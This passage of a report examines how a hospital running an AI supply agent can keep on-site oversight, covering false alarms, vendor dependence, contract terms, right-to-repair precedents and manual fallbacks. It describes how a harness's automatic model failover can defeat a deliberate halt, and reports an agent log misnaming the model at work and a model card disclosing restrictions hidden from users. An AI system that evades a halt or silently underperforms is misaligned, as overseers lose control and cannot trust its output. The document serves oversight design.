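**Reducing false alarms.** If two of the 1,000 weekly orders are faulty, an alarm that detects 90 percent of faulty orders but also goes off for 5 percent of good ones will sound about 52 times a week, and only one alarm in 29 will be real. If it went off for only 0.5 percent of good orders, the buyer would have about seven alarms a week to check, and about one in four would be real.

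People who see too many warnings stop reading them. The blog essay gives the example of the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that paused so often for minor faults that operators pressed a key to continue out of habit. Six patients received massive overdoses. Even a clear warning may not be enough. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 56 percent accepted malicious code despite an explicit alert. An alarm for a serious breach should therefore pause the action until the buyer decides, and show her what happened and what she can do.

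It may also help to ask the overseer about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its requests to carry out single actions. This is weak evidence that they spot more faults in plans, since people may reject a plan just because they prefer another. But a buyer could reasonably spend ten minutes reviewing the agent's purchasing plan for the week, which she could never do for each order.

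**A second person to consult.** In the X-ray experiments, between 59 and 68 percent of corrections involved two or more participants, whether people or agents. The buyer should have a colleague she can phone when she is unsure about what she sees. She must be free to halt the agent before she calls, so that the stop isn't delayed if the colleague is unavailable. The colleague can also review her approvals each month. Yu and colleagues recommend such checks when one reviewer has approved a long run of an agent's work, and they suggest rotating reviewers so that no one handles too much of it. The hospital could rotate the role among three buyers, as long as each serves often enough to remember how to halt the agent.

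## Buying an agent without depending on the vendor to control it

Even a trained buyer with written authority can use only the controls the hospital obtained when it bought the supply agent. The hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so it should settle then how it will stop the agent and keep working without it.

### Two dangers of dependence

A site such as a hospital may be unable to stop its agent, for example when the agent is sending wrong orders from an account that only the vendor can suspend. The site may also be unable to keep working if the vendor stops the agent because of a government order, a dispute or a bankruptcy. A safeguard against one of these dangers can leave the site with no protection against the other.

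A safeguard against outages can make an agent harder to halt. Suppose the harness switches to a second model whenever the first fails. If the overseer tries to halt the agent by revoking its access to the first model, the harness treats this as an outage and the agent keeps placing orders. A deliberate halt must therefore also disable the automatic switch. Conversely, an agent that shuts down whenever it loses contact with its vendor will not run unsupervised, but it also stops placing the hospital's orders whenever the vendor's servers fail.

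The four cases below mainly concern the second danger. Only one involves an AI model that businesses used for agents, but in all four, users found that the system's maker, or software the maker had supplied, determined whether the system worked.

### Trains that would not start

Koleje Dolnośląskie, a Polish regional railway, hired an independent workshop, SPS, to service four Impuls trains built by Newag. When SPS finished, it could not start the trains and faced a penalty of more than 2 million złoty (about €0.5 million), according to Rollingstock World. The railway sent the trains back to Newag, which fixed the fault for an additional payment.

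SPS turned to Dragon Sector, a group of ethical hackers, who spent several months studying the trains' software. RAILTARGET reports that they found the GPS coordinates of repair workshops in the code, and a condition that disabled a train after it spent more than 10 days in the wrong workshop. Other conditions reportedly stopped a train after a part was replaced without authorisation, or after a million kilometres.

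Newag denies deliberately causing faults. In a statement quoted by Radio Kraków, it said that nobody had produced evidence against it and that it had itself alerted the authorities to unauthorised interference with its trains' software. According to 404 Media, Newag also demanded that the repaired trains be taken out of service because hacking might have made them unsafe. The engineers replied that they had not altered the controllers' code and that every train still ran the original software, Railway Technology reports.

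Krechetov and Savenkova reported that Newag then sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw, that SPS was preparing a counterclaim, and that Poland's antitrust authorities and prosecutors had taken up the case. About two years after the affair became public, Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts To Make Train Repairs* described two Newag suits in separate courts, one for $1.7 million and the other for $1.36 million. Newag's responsibility for the locks was still in dispute.

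SPS had competent mechanics on site, but if the engineers are right, mechanical skill alone could not have started the trains. The mechanics needed to know about a condition in the code that Krechetov and Savenkova describe as undocumented. Newag's copyright claims also made looking for that condition legally risky.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and customers lost access three days later after the US government ordered the company to suspend it. A source at Anthropic told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government phoned at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected organisations. The written order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend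 access to Fable 5* (2026), and Axios reports that users lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

Anthropic had about nine hours' warning from the phone call. Its customers had less than five hours even if they heard about the written order at once, and some learned of it from an error message. Perez notes that a recent executive order on AI security did not specify who could order a model's withdrawal, so customers had no official procedure to plan around.

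Buying the model through another company did not protect customers from losing access. Amazon's cloud service revoked access in every region at Anthropic's request, according to a copy of its notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant the same day. IsDown's page labels Amazon's outage "Minor", and its copy of Anthropic's own notice, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), has the same label. A deployer whose alerts covered only major outages could have missed both.

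The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers who used it through the Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds waited longer. The model came back with a new safety filter, which Anthropic says flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A business that had tested its agent in early June therefore needed to test it again.

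Anthropic's other models kept working, so many businesses could move to one of them. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes how hard the move was for Gene Kim, who writes books on running computer systems reliably. Kim had built a personal information system with Fable 5 and ran it with several agents. The day before the shutdown, he heard that the model would go away in ten days. He planned to have Fable 5 write full instructions, then check that Opus, a weaker Claude model, could run the system from those instructions alone, but the shutdown came about one day into this work.

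Two of Kim's agents switched to Opus in the middle of their conversations. Kim turned off 12 timers and a list of scheduled jobs, but another scheduled job still ran at 3 a.m. One agent's log entries named Fable all day although Opus was doing the work, and a dashboard showed no problems. Opus also stopped before running a command because it relied on the program's outdated help text. Fable had inspected the code, found that the help text was wrong and run the command.

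Kim recovered in about three hours. He found instructions, about 80 percent complete, that Fable had drafted but never filed, and gave them to two new sessions of Opus. He was an expert, had built the system, and could open every file in it. A hospital whose vendor runs the harness could not have searched for the missing instructions, so the vendor would have had to do the whole recovery.

### An email account and a robot that depended on distant servers

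In July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft suspended its services to the company. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data although its licences were fully paid, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). The suspension disrupted employees' email and Teams accounts, and Nayara turned to an Indian provider, Rediff, for temporary communications, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

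Nayara also sued. The Delhi High Court issued notice of the case, and Microsoft restored service two days later, before the scheduled hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). Microsoft said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU (Lokmat Times, *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case*, 2025).

The refinery cut its operations during this period, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. After the restoration, Nayara said that its business had not been disrupted and its data were intact, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. A capable administrator could set up new mailboxes elsewhere, but could not retrieve old messages from Microsoft's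 servers. A recent copy on Nayara's own machines would have kept those messages available, though the legal problem would have remained.

Embodied, the American maker of a $799 talking robot for children called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing after a funding round fell through. Moxie needed language models in the cloud to hold a conversation, so once Embodied's servers shut down for good, parents would have no way to keep even an undamaged robot talking. Embodied's engineers then offered OpenMoxie, software that lets owners run a replacement server at home. The robot first had to receive an update from Embodied, so owners still depended on the company's engineers to do this work before the servers shut down.

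### What a contract can change

No contract can guarantee that a vendor will keep an agent running. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the Fable withdrawal, notes that most agreements with AI providers allow broad suspension for regulatory compliance. It advises customers to find out what remedies they would have if this happened. A hospital can also use the contract to secure the keys, records and help it would need during a suspension.

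The table lists nine terms in roughly the order a buyer will need them. A vendor can reasonably raise the objections listed, and a small hospital may not get every term.

| Term | Cost to the hospital | Likely objection | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator credentials | Staff time to manage accounts | Security: staff may lose or misuse them | Two trained administrators, and a vendor login that the hospital can suspend |
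| Halt without a vendor connection | Perhaps a local gateway or server | Liability for damage from an abrupt stop | The vendor documents a controlled stop, and the hospital accepts the risk of using another |
| Readable logs | A little storage and more reading time | Trade secrets in the agent's instructions | Logs that leave out those instructions |
| Notice and refusal of updates | Testing, and perhaps a fee to keep an old version | Security: old versions keep known flaws | Urgent security fixes go in at once |
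| Training and manuals | Staff time, repeated when people leave | Trade secrets, and liability for poor repairs | Confidential manuals and a list of permitted repairs |
| Support during mass failures | A higher fee | Staff would be idle on ordinary days | A guarantee for urgent calls only |
| Data export | Regular copying and secure storage | Security of the copies, and trade secrets | Encrypted copies of the hospital's own records |
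| Substitute model | A second supplier and regular tests | Liability for worse results | Fewer powers for the agent while it uses the substitute |
| Escrow | A yearly fee and a trial installation | Trade secrets | Release only after listed events |

### Terms for installation

The hospital should open the agent's accounts at the supplier, the bank and the email service in its own name. If the vendor opens them during installation, the contract should make the final payment depend on the vendor handing over the administrator credentials. Credentials can be stolen from either party. The vendor may reasonably object that a careless hospital administrator could let a thief into all these accounts, but a single theft from a vendor that holds many hospitals' credentials could affect all of those hospitals.

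The contract should specify that the hospital can stop all new actions while the vendor's connection is down, and that neither the vendor nor an automatic process may restart the agent. The wording "The product includes a stop function" is too weak, because it would cover a button on the vendor's web page. The contract should also state that a halt does not breach any minimum-use commitment, since the overseer's decision could otherwise trigger a penalty.

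For each action, the logs should record the time, the information the agent used, the account it acted through and the model that produced the instruction. The harness should take the model's name from the service that answered the request, because the agent's own label was wrong in Kim's case. At 200 orders a day and 50 kilobytes of records per order, a year's logs would take up less than 4 gigabytes, so storage cost is a poor reason to refuse them.

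The hospital also needs its own copy of the agent's prompts and outputs. According to GitHub, Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep theirs for up to 30 days. The other Claude models on GitHub had no such retention. Anthropic keeps these records to detect misuse and then deletes them, so an overseer investigating an error from two months ago would find nothing in them. The hospital should ask what the vendor keeps and what it will hand over.

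### Terms for the years of use

A vendor can change how well an agent works in ways its user cannot see. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Fable 5's model card, the document describing the model at its release. The card disclosed limits on the model's help with developing advanced AI models and stated that these "will not be visible to the user". Ready, who builds small AI models for a travel business, objected that he could not tell a hidden restriction from an ordinary mistake. Two days later, Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reported that Anthropic had backtracked on the policy.

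Anthropic had said that the limits would affect only 0.03 percent of developers, and they would not have affected an agent that orders gloves. But that agent's overseer has the same difficulty as Ready if her vendor changes the model without telling her. The contract should require the vendor to give notice of any change to the model, the harness or the agent's permissions, and to let the hospital try the new version before it goes live. It should also let the hospital keep the old version for a fixed period, unless the update fixes an urgent security flaw.

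The vendor may be unable to promise much notice before a model is retired because it rents the model from another firm. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that it would retire six models on 1 September, and suggested replacements for each. A vendor that gets a month's notice cannot honestly promise its own customers three months. The hospital should ask to see the notice period in the vendor's agreement with the model's developer. Longer commitments are sometimes possible. For example, GitHub kept one of the six models available to individual subscribers on annual plans.

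Manuals should cover installation, ordinary faults, repairs and recovery, and the hospital should keep a copy it can open without the vendor's website. After the Newag affair, a buyer should also require a complete list of the conditions under which the product stops or refuses to start, so that the contract can make an undisclosed lock a breach. The contract should also let the hospital's technicians inspect and repair the product, because repair laws may not give them that right. A good way to test a manual is to give it to someone who has never seen the system. Kim was about to run that test on Opus when he lost Fable.

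Vendors usually write support promises for ordinary days, not for a failure that affects many customers at once, like the San Francisco blackout. The contract should therefore set a maximum wait for urgent calls that applies however many customers are calling. It should also list the events this promise excludes. If those include network failures and government orders, the hospital should plan to manage them without the vendor's help.

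A refund is unlikely to cover the loss. If the agent costs $4,000 a month and the contract refunds a quarter of the fee after a long outage, the hospital would get $1,000. Two extra buyers at $80,000 a year each would cost about $8,300 for 19 days. A larger penalty might persuade the vendor to prepare better, but the vendor would probably raise its price to cover the risk.

### Terms for losing the vendor

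A right to export data when the contract ends is of little use if the hospital loses access first, as Nayara found. The hospital should receive an automatic copy every night of its orders, supplier lists, spending rules and the instructions its own staff wrote for the agent. Another program must be able to read the files, and the hospital should check this from time to time.

A substitute model should come from a different developer, since one order removed two of Anthropic's models at once. Mishcon de Reya also recommends that boards examine their dependence on American technology in general. A model run on the hospital's own computers would stay available if its vendor closed, though Kim warned that governments may also outlaw some models because of where they come from.

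Kim's experience is mixed evidence about how hard it is to switch. He later moved work from Anthropic's Claude Code to OpenAI's Codex and found the effort "close to zero", because his prompts and skills (reusable instructions) carried over. Yet Opus, from the same developer as Fable, had at first been unable to operate the tools that Fable built. So even if a vendor says its harness supports several models, they may not all be able to do the job. Every three months, the hospital could feed 200 past orders to the substitute model, without letting it place any, and have a buyer compare the results. At three minutes per order, each round would take ten hours.

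A customer can prepare for a vendor's collapse through escrow. The vendor deposits its source code with a neutral third party, which releases it to the customer if a listed event occurs, usually bankruptcy or the end of support. This can work well for software that runs on the customer's own machines, as long as the deposit is current and includes everything needed to build and install it. A hospital should pay someone outside the vendor's team to check this with a trial installation.

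Escrow fails for a hosted model for several reasons. The vendor usually rents the model and has no right to deposit it. The model's developer is unlikely to deposit it, because it is the company's most valuable trade secret and a thief could misuse it. Even if the hospital received the model, it would need suitable computers and people who could run them. The events that usually trigger a release from escrow would not have covered the Fable withdrawal, since Anthropic was still in business and a government order stood in the way.

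The hospital can still place the harness, tool connections and configuration in escrow, then connect them to the substitute model. Escrow would have given Moxie's owners something like OpenMoxie without making them rely on the goodwill of engineers at a closing company. The yearly escrow fee may exceed the benefit for a glove-ordering agent, because buyers could order by hand while the hospital found another product. Escrow makes more sense for custom software that the hospital could not replace for months.

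### What European law gives the buyer

The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch. It probably covers most agents that a vendor hosts as a standard service. The contract cannot require more than two months' notice to start a switch, and the vendor must normally complete the transfer within 30 days while keeping the service running. If that is technically impossible, the vendor may take up to seven months but must justify the delay. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, vendors may no longer charge for switching.

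These rules give the hospital its order history but not the vendor's model or harness, because the Act excludes material protected as intellectual property or trade secrets. The rules also depend on an orderly departure. A 30-day transfer does not help a customer whose service ends suddenly, and a bankrupt vendor may have no staff left to carry it out. Vendors have lighter duties for services built largely to one customer's specification, so a hospital that commissions its own agent should write the switching terms into the contract. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed reducing the duties further for some customised services, so buyers should check the current text.

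The Act also gives users of connected machines, which should include delivery robots, a right to the data those machines generate. The data could help a technician diagnose a fault, but this right does not require the manufacturer to hand over a control that halts or restarts the robot.

Banks and insurers in the EU have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. For technology that supports a critical or important function, they must identify alternatives and have a documented and sufficiently tested exit plan. Their contracts must provide for a transition period in which the vendor continues the service, and for the return of data in an accessible format if the vendor becomes insolvent or closes. A bank that uses an agent to process payments would probably have to meet these requirements. A hospital's supply agent falls outside the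 Act, but the hospital could still test an exit plan to find out whether its buyers can work from the exported files.

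## What the right-to-repair dispute shows about local technicians

A contract can give the hospital's technicians access to the agent, but a small buyer may have to accept whatever terms the vendor offers. Owners of tractors, weapons and ventilators have had the same problem, and many want the law to guarantee the access they could not negotiate. Their campaign for a "right to repair" has produced a detailed record of what a local technician needs from a manufacturer.

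Owners mostly want diagnostic software, manuals, spare parts and an end to locks that tie a part to one machine. Such a lock, often called parts pairing, gives each electronic part an identity that the machine checks. A mechanic can fit a working replacement, but the machine will not accept it until the manufacturer's software registers it. Newag's trains reportedly had a similar lock. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued in *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2023) that the spread of software had given companies new ways to limit repair.

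### John Deere and its farmers

Deere makes the only software that can carry out every electronic repair on its farm equipment, and the FTC says Deere used to supply it only to authorised dealers. A farmer whose combine stopped mid-harvest might have the right part and know how to fit it but still have to wait for a dealer's technician. In its complaint, quoted by DRG News (2025), the FTC says these restrictions wasted farmers' own labour, disrupted planting and harvesting, and raised the cost of repairs.

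Deere had already promised farm groups better access in memorandums of understanding. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reports that the promised tools were often unavailable, overpriced or worse than the dealers' versions, and that the memorandums had few or no means of enforcement.

The FTC and several states sued Deere in January 2025. That July, Deere launched PRO Service, which John Deere's *Self-Repair Made Easy* describes as an enhanced self-repair tool. The two sides settled on 8 July 2026. Deere admitted no wrongdoing but agreed that, for ten years, it would give owners and independent mechanics the same repair resources its dealers get. The settlement has the force of law only once a judge signs it, but Deere agreed to comply in the meantime.

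The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, lists 27 repair capabilities, including reading and clearing fault codes, disabling an electronic lock to allow a repair, and reprogramming a replacement part. By 31 December 2026, Deere must also let owners run diagnostics and reprogram parts offline, which matters on a farm with no signal.

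The order also tries to close the loopholes that weakened the earlier promises. Once more than half of Deere's US dealer locations have a new repair tool, owners must be able to get it too. Deere must tell its dealers not to retaliate against farmers who do their own repairs, and it must report complaints to the regulators. Prices must be "fair and reasonable". In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), the FTC's current chairman says this should stop Deere from offering tools at prices farmers can't pay. But the definition of "fair and reasonable" lists seven factors, including dealers' costs and inflation, so the parties could still argue over a price.

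Some Deere machines use engines from a supplier that the order calls only "Company A", and Deere must seek that company's approval before owners can reprogram those engines' controllers. An AI vendor that rents its model from another firm would have the same problem if a law required it to open the model to hospitals.

Farmers had also brought a class action, which Deere agreed in April 2026 to settle for $99 million. 404 Media puts the payout at about $395 per farmer after legal fees. One advocate recommended opting out, because farmers who accept the settlement give up the right to sue over similar repair problems (Johnson, *Deadline approaching for eligible farmers to opt out*, 2026). Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer, asked the court to suspend the deadlines, alleging that records from 13 farms contained duplicates and lacked some repair invoices (Martin, *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere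 Settlement Deadlines*, 2026). A judge rejected the request (DTN Progressive Farmer, *Judge Denies Farm Challenge to $99M John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, 7 December 2026), and a hearing on the settlement's fairness was due in January.

Willie Cade, who campaigns for farmers' repair rights, complained that the claims depend on labour records that only Deere holds. A hospital seeking compensation for faulty orders would have a similar problem if only the vendor kept the agent's logs.

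Few farmers seem to use Deere's new PRO Service software so far. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Wired article that put the number of daily users at about a thousand a year after launch. That figure understates how many farmers use the software, since they need it only when something breaks. But the Wired reporter also found that Deere struggled to make customers aware of the tool, which limits how much the right to repair helps them.

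### The US military

Repair restrictions can be harder on a ship's crew than on a farmer, because a ship at sea may be weeks away from a contractor. Navy Secretary John Phelan told senators in June 2025 that six of the eight ovens were broken on an aircraft carrier that serves more than 15,000 meals a day, and that the crew was not allowed to fix them. In a 2019 essay for the New York Times, Elle Ekman, a Marine Corps logistics officer, described marines in Japan sending engines back to contractors in the United States instead of repairing them. The marines lost repair time and the practice they would need in a war, when contractors might not be able to reach them.

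In April 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to include repair rights in new contracts and to seek them in existing ones. Adding them to existing contracts is harder, because a contractor that has already won the sale has little reason to give up repair work.

Congress has tried to make such rights general. Both chambers put repair provisions in their versions of the 2026 defence bill, but negotiators removed them from the final text in December 2025. In June 2026, the House Armed Services Committee added a new amendment to the 2027 bill. The amendment would give the Defense Department access to the technical data it needs for maintenance, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) reports that a month later, the second-in-command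 of the Marine Corps wrote that contractors' limits on repair data were causing "significant" issues.

*Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) explains that contractors fear losing revenue and control of their intellectual property. These are fair commercial concerns, and the government could meet them by paying more for the data, but they do not show that a sailor would repair an oven badly. The dispute was still open in late October 2026. Despite the committee's vote, the amendment could still fail in the final negotiations, since the previous year's provisions had got further before they were dropped.

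### Ventilators and other hospital equipment

Hospitals use both their own technicians and independent firms to maintain medical devices. When COVID-19 filled intensive care units in 2020, some of these technicians tried to build one working ventilator out of two broken ones. Motherboard, a technology news site, reported that moving a good screen from one Puritan Bennett 840 to another also required software to match the screen to its new breathing unit. Technicians who could not get that software from the manufacturer, Medtronic, used homemade copies of its hardware key bought from a hacker in Poland.

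Technicians still made these repairs despite the lock, but it led them to use unofficial tools that nobody had checked. A manufacturer that withholds a safe tool should therefore compare the tool's risks with those of whatever technicians will use instead.

Manufacturers say that independent servicing can injure patients. Congress asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to examine the question, and the agency reported in 2018 that it had too little evidence to conclude that third-party servicing was a widespread public health problem. It found that many manufacturers and independent firms did high-quality work, and called the independent firms critical to American healthcare. Most of the reports of injuries and deaths blamed on bad servicing concerned "remanufacturing", which means changing a device's performance, safety specifications or intended use.

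The FDA looked for a widespread danger from independent servicing and did not find one, so manufacturers have little basis for a blanket ban. But the agency did not prove that independent servicing is as safe as the manufacturers' own. Its evidence was thin, partly because an injury report may not identify who last serviced the device.

The distinction between servicing and remanufacturing is also useful for an AI agent. If the hospital's buyer restores last week's ordering rules, she is servicing the agent. Rewriting its instructions so that it also chooses drugs for patients would be remanufacturing, because it gives the agent a new purpose that nobody has tested it for. A deployer could let its overseer restore earlier rules on her own but require a review before she changes the agent's purpose.

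### Emissions, liability and cybersecurity

Manufacturers of diesel equipment have argued that repair software would let owners disable pollution controls. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 2020 that people had removed these controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in about a decade. But the agency enforces the Clean Air Act, and guidance announced by EPA (2026) says that manufacturers can no longer use that law to justify withholding repair tools. EPA's *Freedom to Fix Guidance* extends the point to all types of vehicles and equipment. According to Farm Equipment's *EPA issues guidance on self repair of nonroad engines*, an association of equipment distributors thought the February guidance changed neither law nor practice, which would mean the emissions argument was already weak before the EPA issued it.

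The National Law Review notes that manufacturers also worry about liability and about trade secrets in repair manuals. Legislators can deal with much of the liability concern in the law itself. New York's repair law, for example, protects manufacturers from liability for damage caused by independent repairs.

The cybersecurity argument is harder to answer. In 2020, Massachusetts voters approved a law requiring carmakers to open their cars' wireless data systems to owners and independent mechanics. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, warned in June 2023 that an attacker could use this access to remotely operate the steering or brakes of many cars. Two months later, it accepted a short-range wireless alternative that requires the mechanic to be near the car.

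NHTSA's compromise suits an on-site overseer because she is already near the equipment. A technician might have to plug a cable into the delivery robot to change its settings. The supply agent's overseer could have a login that works only on the hospital's network and only for that hospital's agent. Someone who stole the login could still do harm, but could not use it to reach the agents at other hospitals.

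In *Nixing the Fix*, its 2021 report to Congress, the FTC found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' reasons for restricting repair. It had no data showing that independent shops were more likely than authorised ones to misuse customers' information. The report mostly concerned products such as phones and cars. An AI agent with access to a bank account is a more attractive target, so a vendor's security objection deserves a specific answer for each kind of access.

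### What the law gives owners

American repair rights depend on the product and the state. Colorado has covered powered wheelchairs since 2022 and added farm equipment in a 2023 law. New York, Minnesota, California and Oregon have laws for consumer electronics, and Oregon's also restricts parts pairing. All four exclude medical devices, and New York's also excludes products sold only to businesses. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its state's law covers a delivery robot.

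Congress has not yet created a general right to repair. The FTC published a draft *Right to Repair Act* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. A separate bill, the Fair Repair Act, would require manufacturers to provide diagnostic information, parts and tools, according to *Congressman Morelle, Congresswoman Gluesenkamp Perez, and Senator Luján Continue Fight* (Office of Congressman Joe Morelle, 2026).

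The European Union's repair directive has applied since 31 July 2026. Manufacturers of listed products, such as washing machines and phones, must repair them at a reasonable price even after the legal guarantee ends. They may not use contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct repairs without a legitimate reason. The directive protects consumers, so a hospital gains little from it directly. Because the duty to repair falls on the manufacturer, the owner could also be left waiting for an outside technician.

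US copyright law adds another obstacle, because Section 1201 forbids people to bypass a digital lock that protects software, even on a machine they own. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, which expire after three years unless renewed. Tractor owners have had one since 2015 and medical device repairers since 2021, and the Librarian renewed both in October 2024. An exemption makes it lawful to break the lock, but the manufacturer still doesn't have to help, and nobody gains the right to sell a tool for the job. It is therefore mainly useful to a hospital whose technicians can break the lock themselves.

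In the same 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to test generative AI systems for bias and other flaws. The Copyright Office advised against it, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came from AI companies' control of their own platforms, where they can suspend accounts, and not from the ban on breaking digital locks. An overseer of a hosted agent has the same difficulty, because the model runs on someone else's computers and permission to break a lock doesn't give her access to them.

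### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

An AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. A hospital usually has no copy of them, and even if it did, a change that fixed the glove orders might cause errors in the syringe orders. If the model also serves other customers, the hospital cannot safely change it for everyone.

Farmers do not rewrite Deere's software either, so that difference matters less than it first appears. The order lets Deere keep its intellectual property and lets owners reinstall its programs. The hospital could likewise return the agent to an earlier version of the model or harness, if the vendor keeps one available. It could also repair most of what surrounds the model by changing the agent's prompts, permissions, spending limits and tool connections. When the supplier changes its catalogue, for example, adding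 an instruction about boxes and cartons is a better repair than retraining the model.

An agent differs from a farm machine in that most of its decisions have no specification to check them against. Under the order, Deere must provide whatever an owner needs to return a machine to "factory specifications", and a fault code can show that a sensor is out of range. An agent, however, may order 40 cartons of gloves without producing any error, because every part of the software worked as designed. Before anyone can diagnose a fault in that order, the hospital has to write its own specification, such as the usual quantity for each item.

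Deere's order also bases owners' access on what independent dealers have, and it excludes information that never leaves the company. A vendor that does all its own support has no dealers, so a law copied from the order might entitle its customers to almost nothing. A better rule for AI agents would base access on what the vendor's own field engineers can see and change in a single customer's system.

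### Proposals for a right to repair AI

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who leads the AI-testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, proposed a right to repair for AI in a 2024 TED talk and an essay for Wired. She suggested that people should be able to run diagnostics on an AI system, report a problem and see when the company fixes it. Outside groups such as ethical hackers could write patches that anyone could use. A user could also hire an accredited evaluator to test and adapt the system.

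The reporting part would help an overseer most. If one hospital discovered that the agent confuses boxes with cartons, the other 39 could learn about it before their deliveries arrived. Deere's dealers have a system like this, and the order opens its fixes to farmers. But attackers could use a public list of faults to find weaknesses that remain open, so the vendor may need to share some reports only with affected customers until it has fixed the faults.

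Outside patches are less promising. Only the company running a hosted model can patch it. A patch for the harness or the prompts could work, but the hospital would then be trusting a stranger's instructions in a program that spends its money. Hiring an evaluator avoids this problem because the hospital can choose and question the firm, though someone would have to decide which firms to accredit. An evaluation also takes far longer than the few minutes an overseer may have to stop a bad order.

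*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) makes a more detailed proposal: standard reports for flaws in AI systems, legal protection for people who investigate in good faith, and a way to send each report to every company it affects. This would suit agents well because many products share the same few models. It would not oblige a company to fix anything, so it would supplement but not replace a local right to stop an agent.

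### Which rights an overseer needs

Some repair rights, such as suspending a login or lowering a spending limit, can only reduce what the agent does, and the worst result is usually a needless stoppage. Other rights can give the agent new powers. A thief with the right to edit its instructions, for example, could make it order from a fraudulent supplier. The hospital can therefore let one overseer reduce the agent's powers immediately but require a second person to approve any increase. The main exception is an agent whose sudden loss would be dangerous, such as one controlling ventilation.

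The Deere order has a similar safeguard. The first repair capability it lists is checking the user's credentials and authority over the particular machine. The table applies the same idea to the hospital's supply agent.

| Right | How it helps on site | How someone could misuse it | Reasonable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts, permissions and connections | Halts the agent | To interrupt the hospital's ordering | One trained overseer may act alone |
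| Read logs and current settings | Shows what the agent did and with which permissions | To steal business records or learn how to deceive the agent | Read-only access, with passwords removed |
| See manuals and known faults | Helps with diagnosis | To attack a weakness the vendor has not fixed | Restrict details of serious flaws until a fix is ready |
| Run diagnostics offline | Helps when the vendor or network is down | To study a stolen copy of the tool | Tie the tool to the hospital's own system |
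| Restore an earlier version | Corrects a fault caused by an update | To bring back an old security flaw | The vendor marks unsafe versions |
| Edit prompts and limits | Corrects repeated mistakes | To redirect orders or raise spending | A second person approves any added power |
| Add a tool or account | Seldom helps in an emergency | To let the agent act somewhere new | A second person approves it after a test |
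| Copy or change the model's weights | Seldom helps the overseer | To steal the model or remove its safeguards | Leave this to the developer, or to specialists if the hospital runs its own model |

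## Working without the agent and testing the stop

A hospital buyer who halts the supply agent at ten in the morning still has to supply the wards that afternoon. If nobody on staff can place the orders by hand, she has a good reason to leave the agent running even when she doubts it.

The earlier estimate of when to halt put a needless halt at $500 and a run of faulty orders at $20,000, so she should act on a 2.5 percent chance of a real fault. Suppose instead that the hospital has no manual fallback, and that a needless halt costs $10,000 in emergency deliveries and postponed operations. The break-even chance becomes:

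10,000 ÷ 20,000 = 50 percent

She would now be right to wait until the chance of a fault reached 50%. A working fallback therefore makes it sensible to stop the agent much sooner.

### Ukrainian substations, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers, the large switches that connect power lines, at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). Staff at two of the companies watched the cursors on their screens move and open the breakers. The operators had the skill and authority to run the grid, but they could not log back in because the attackers had also changed passwords, E&E News reported.

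The companies sent engineers to the substations, where they switched the equipment to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that this restored all service within three to six hours. One company, Kyivoblenergo, began losing substations at about 3:30 pm and had reconnected all of its 80,000 affected customers by 6:56 pm, even though the attackers had blocked its call centre with a flood of calls.

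The engineers succeeded because the breakers had hand controls that needed no network and the companies still employed people who could use them. SANS warns that utilities that rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems this way. The outage's modest scale also helped, since the same crews might not have reached ten times as many substations in one evening. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, rates the outage's effect on the national power system as low.

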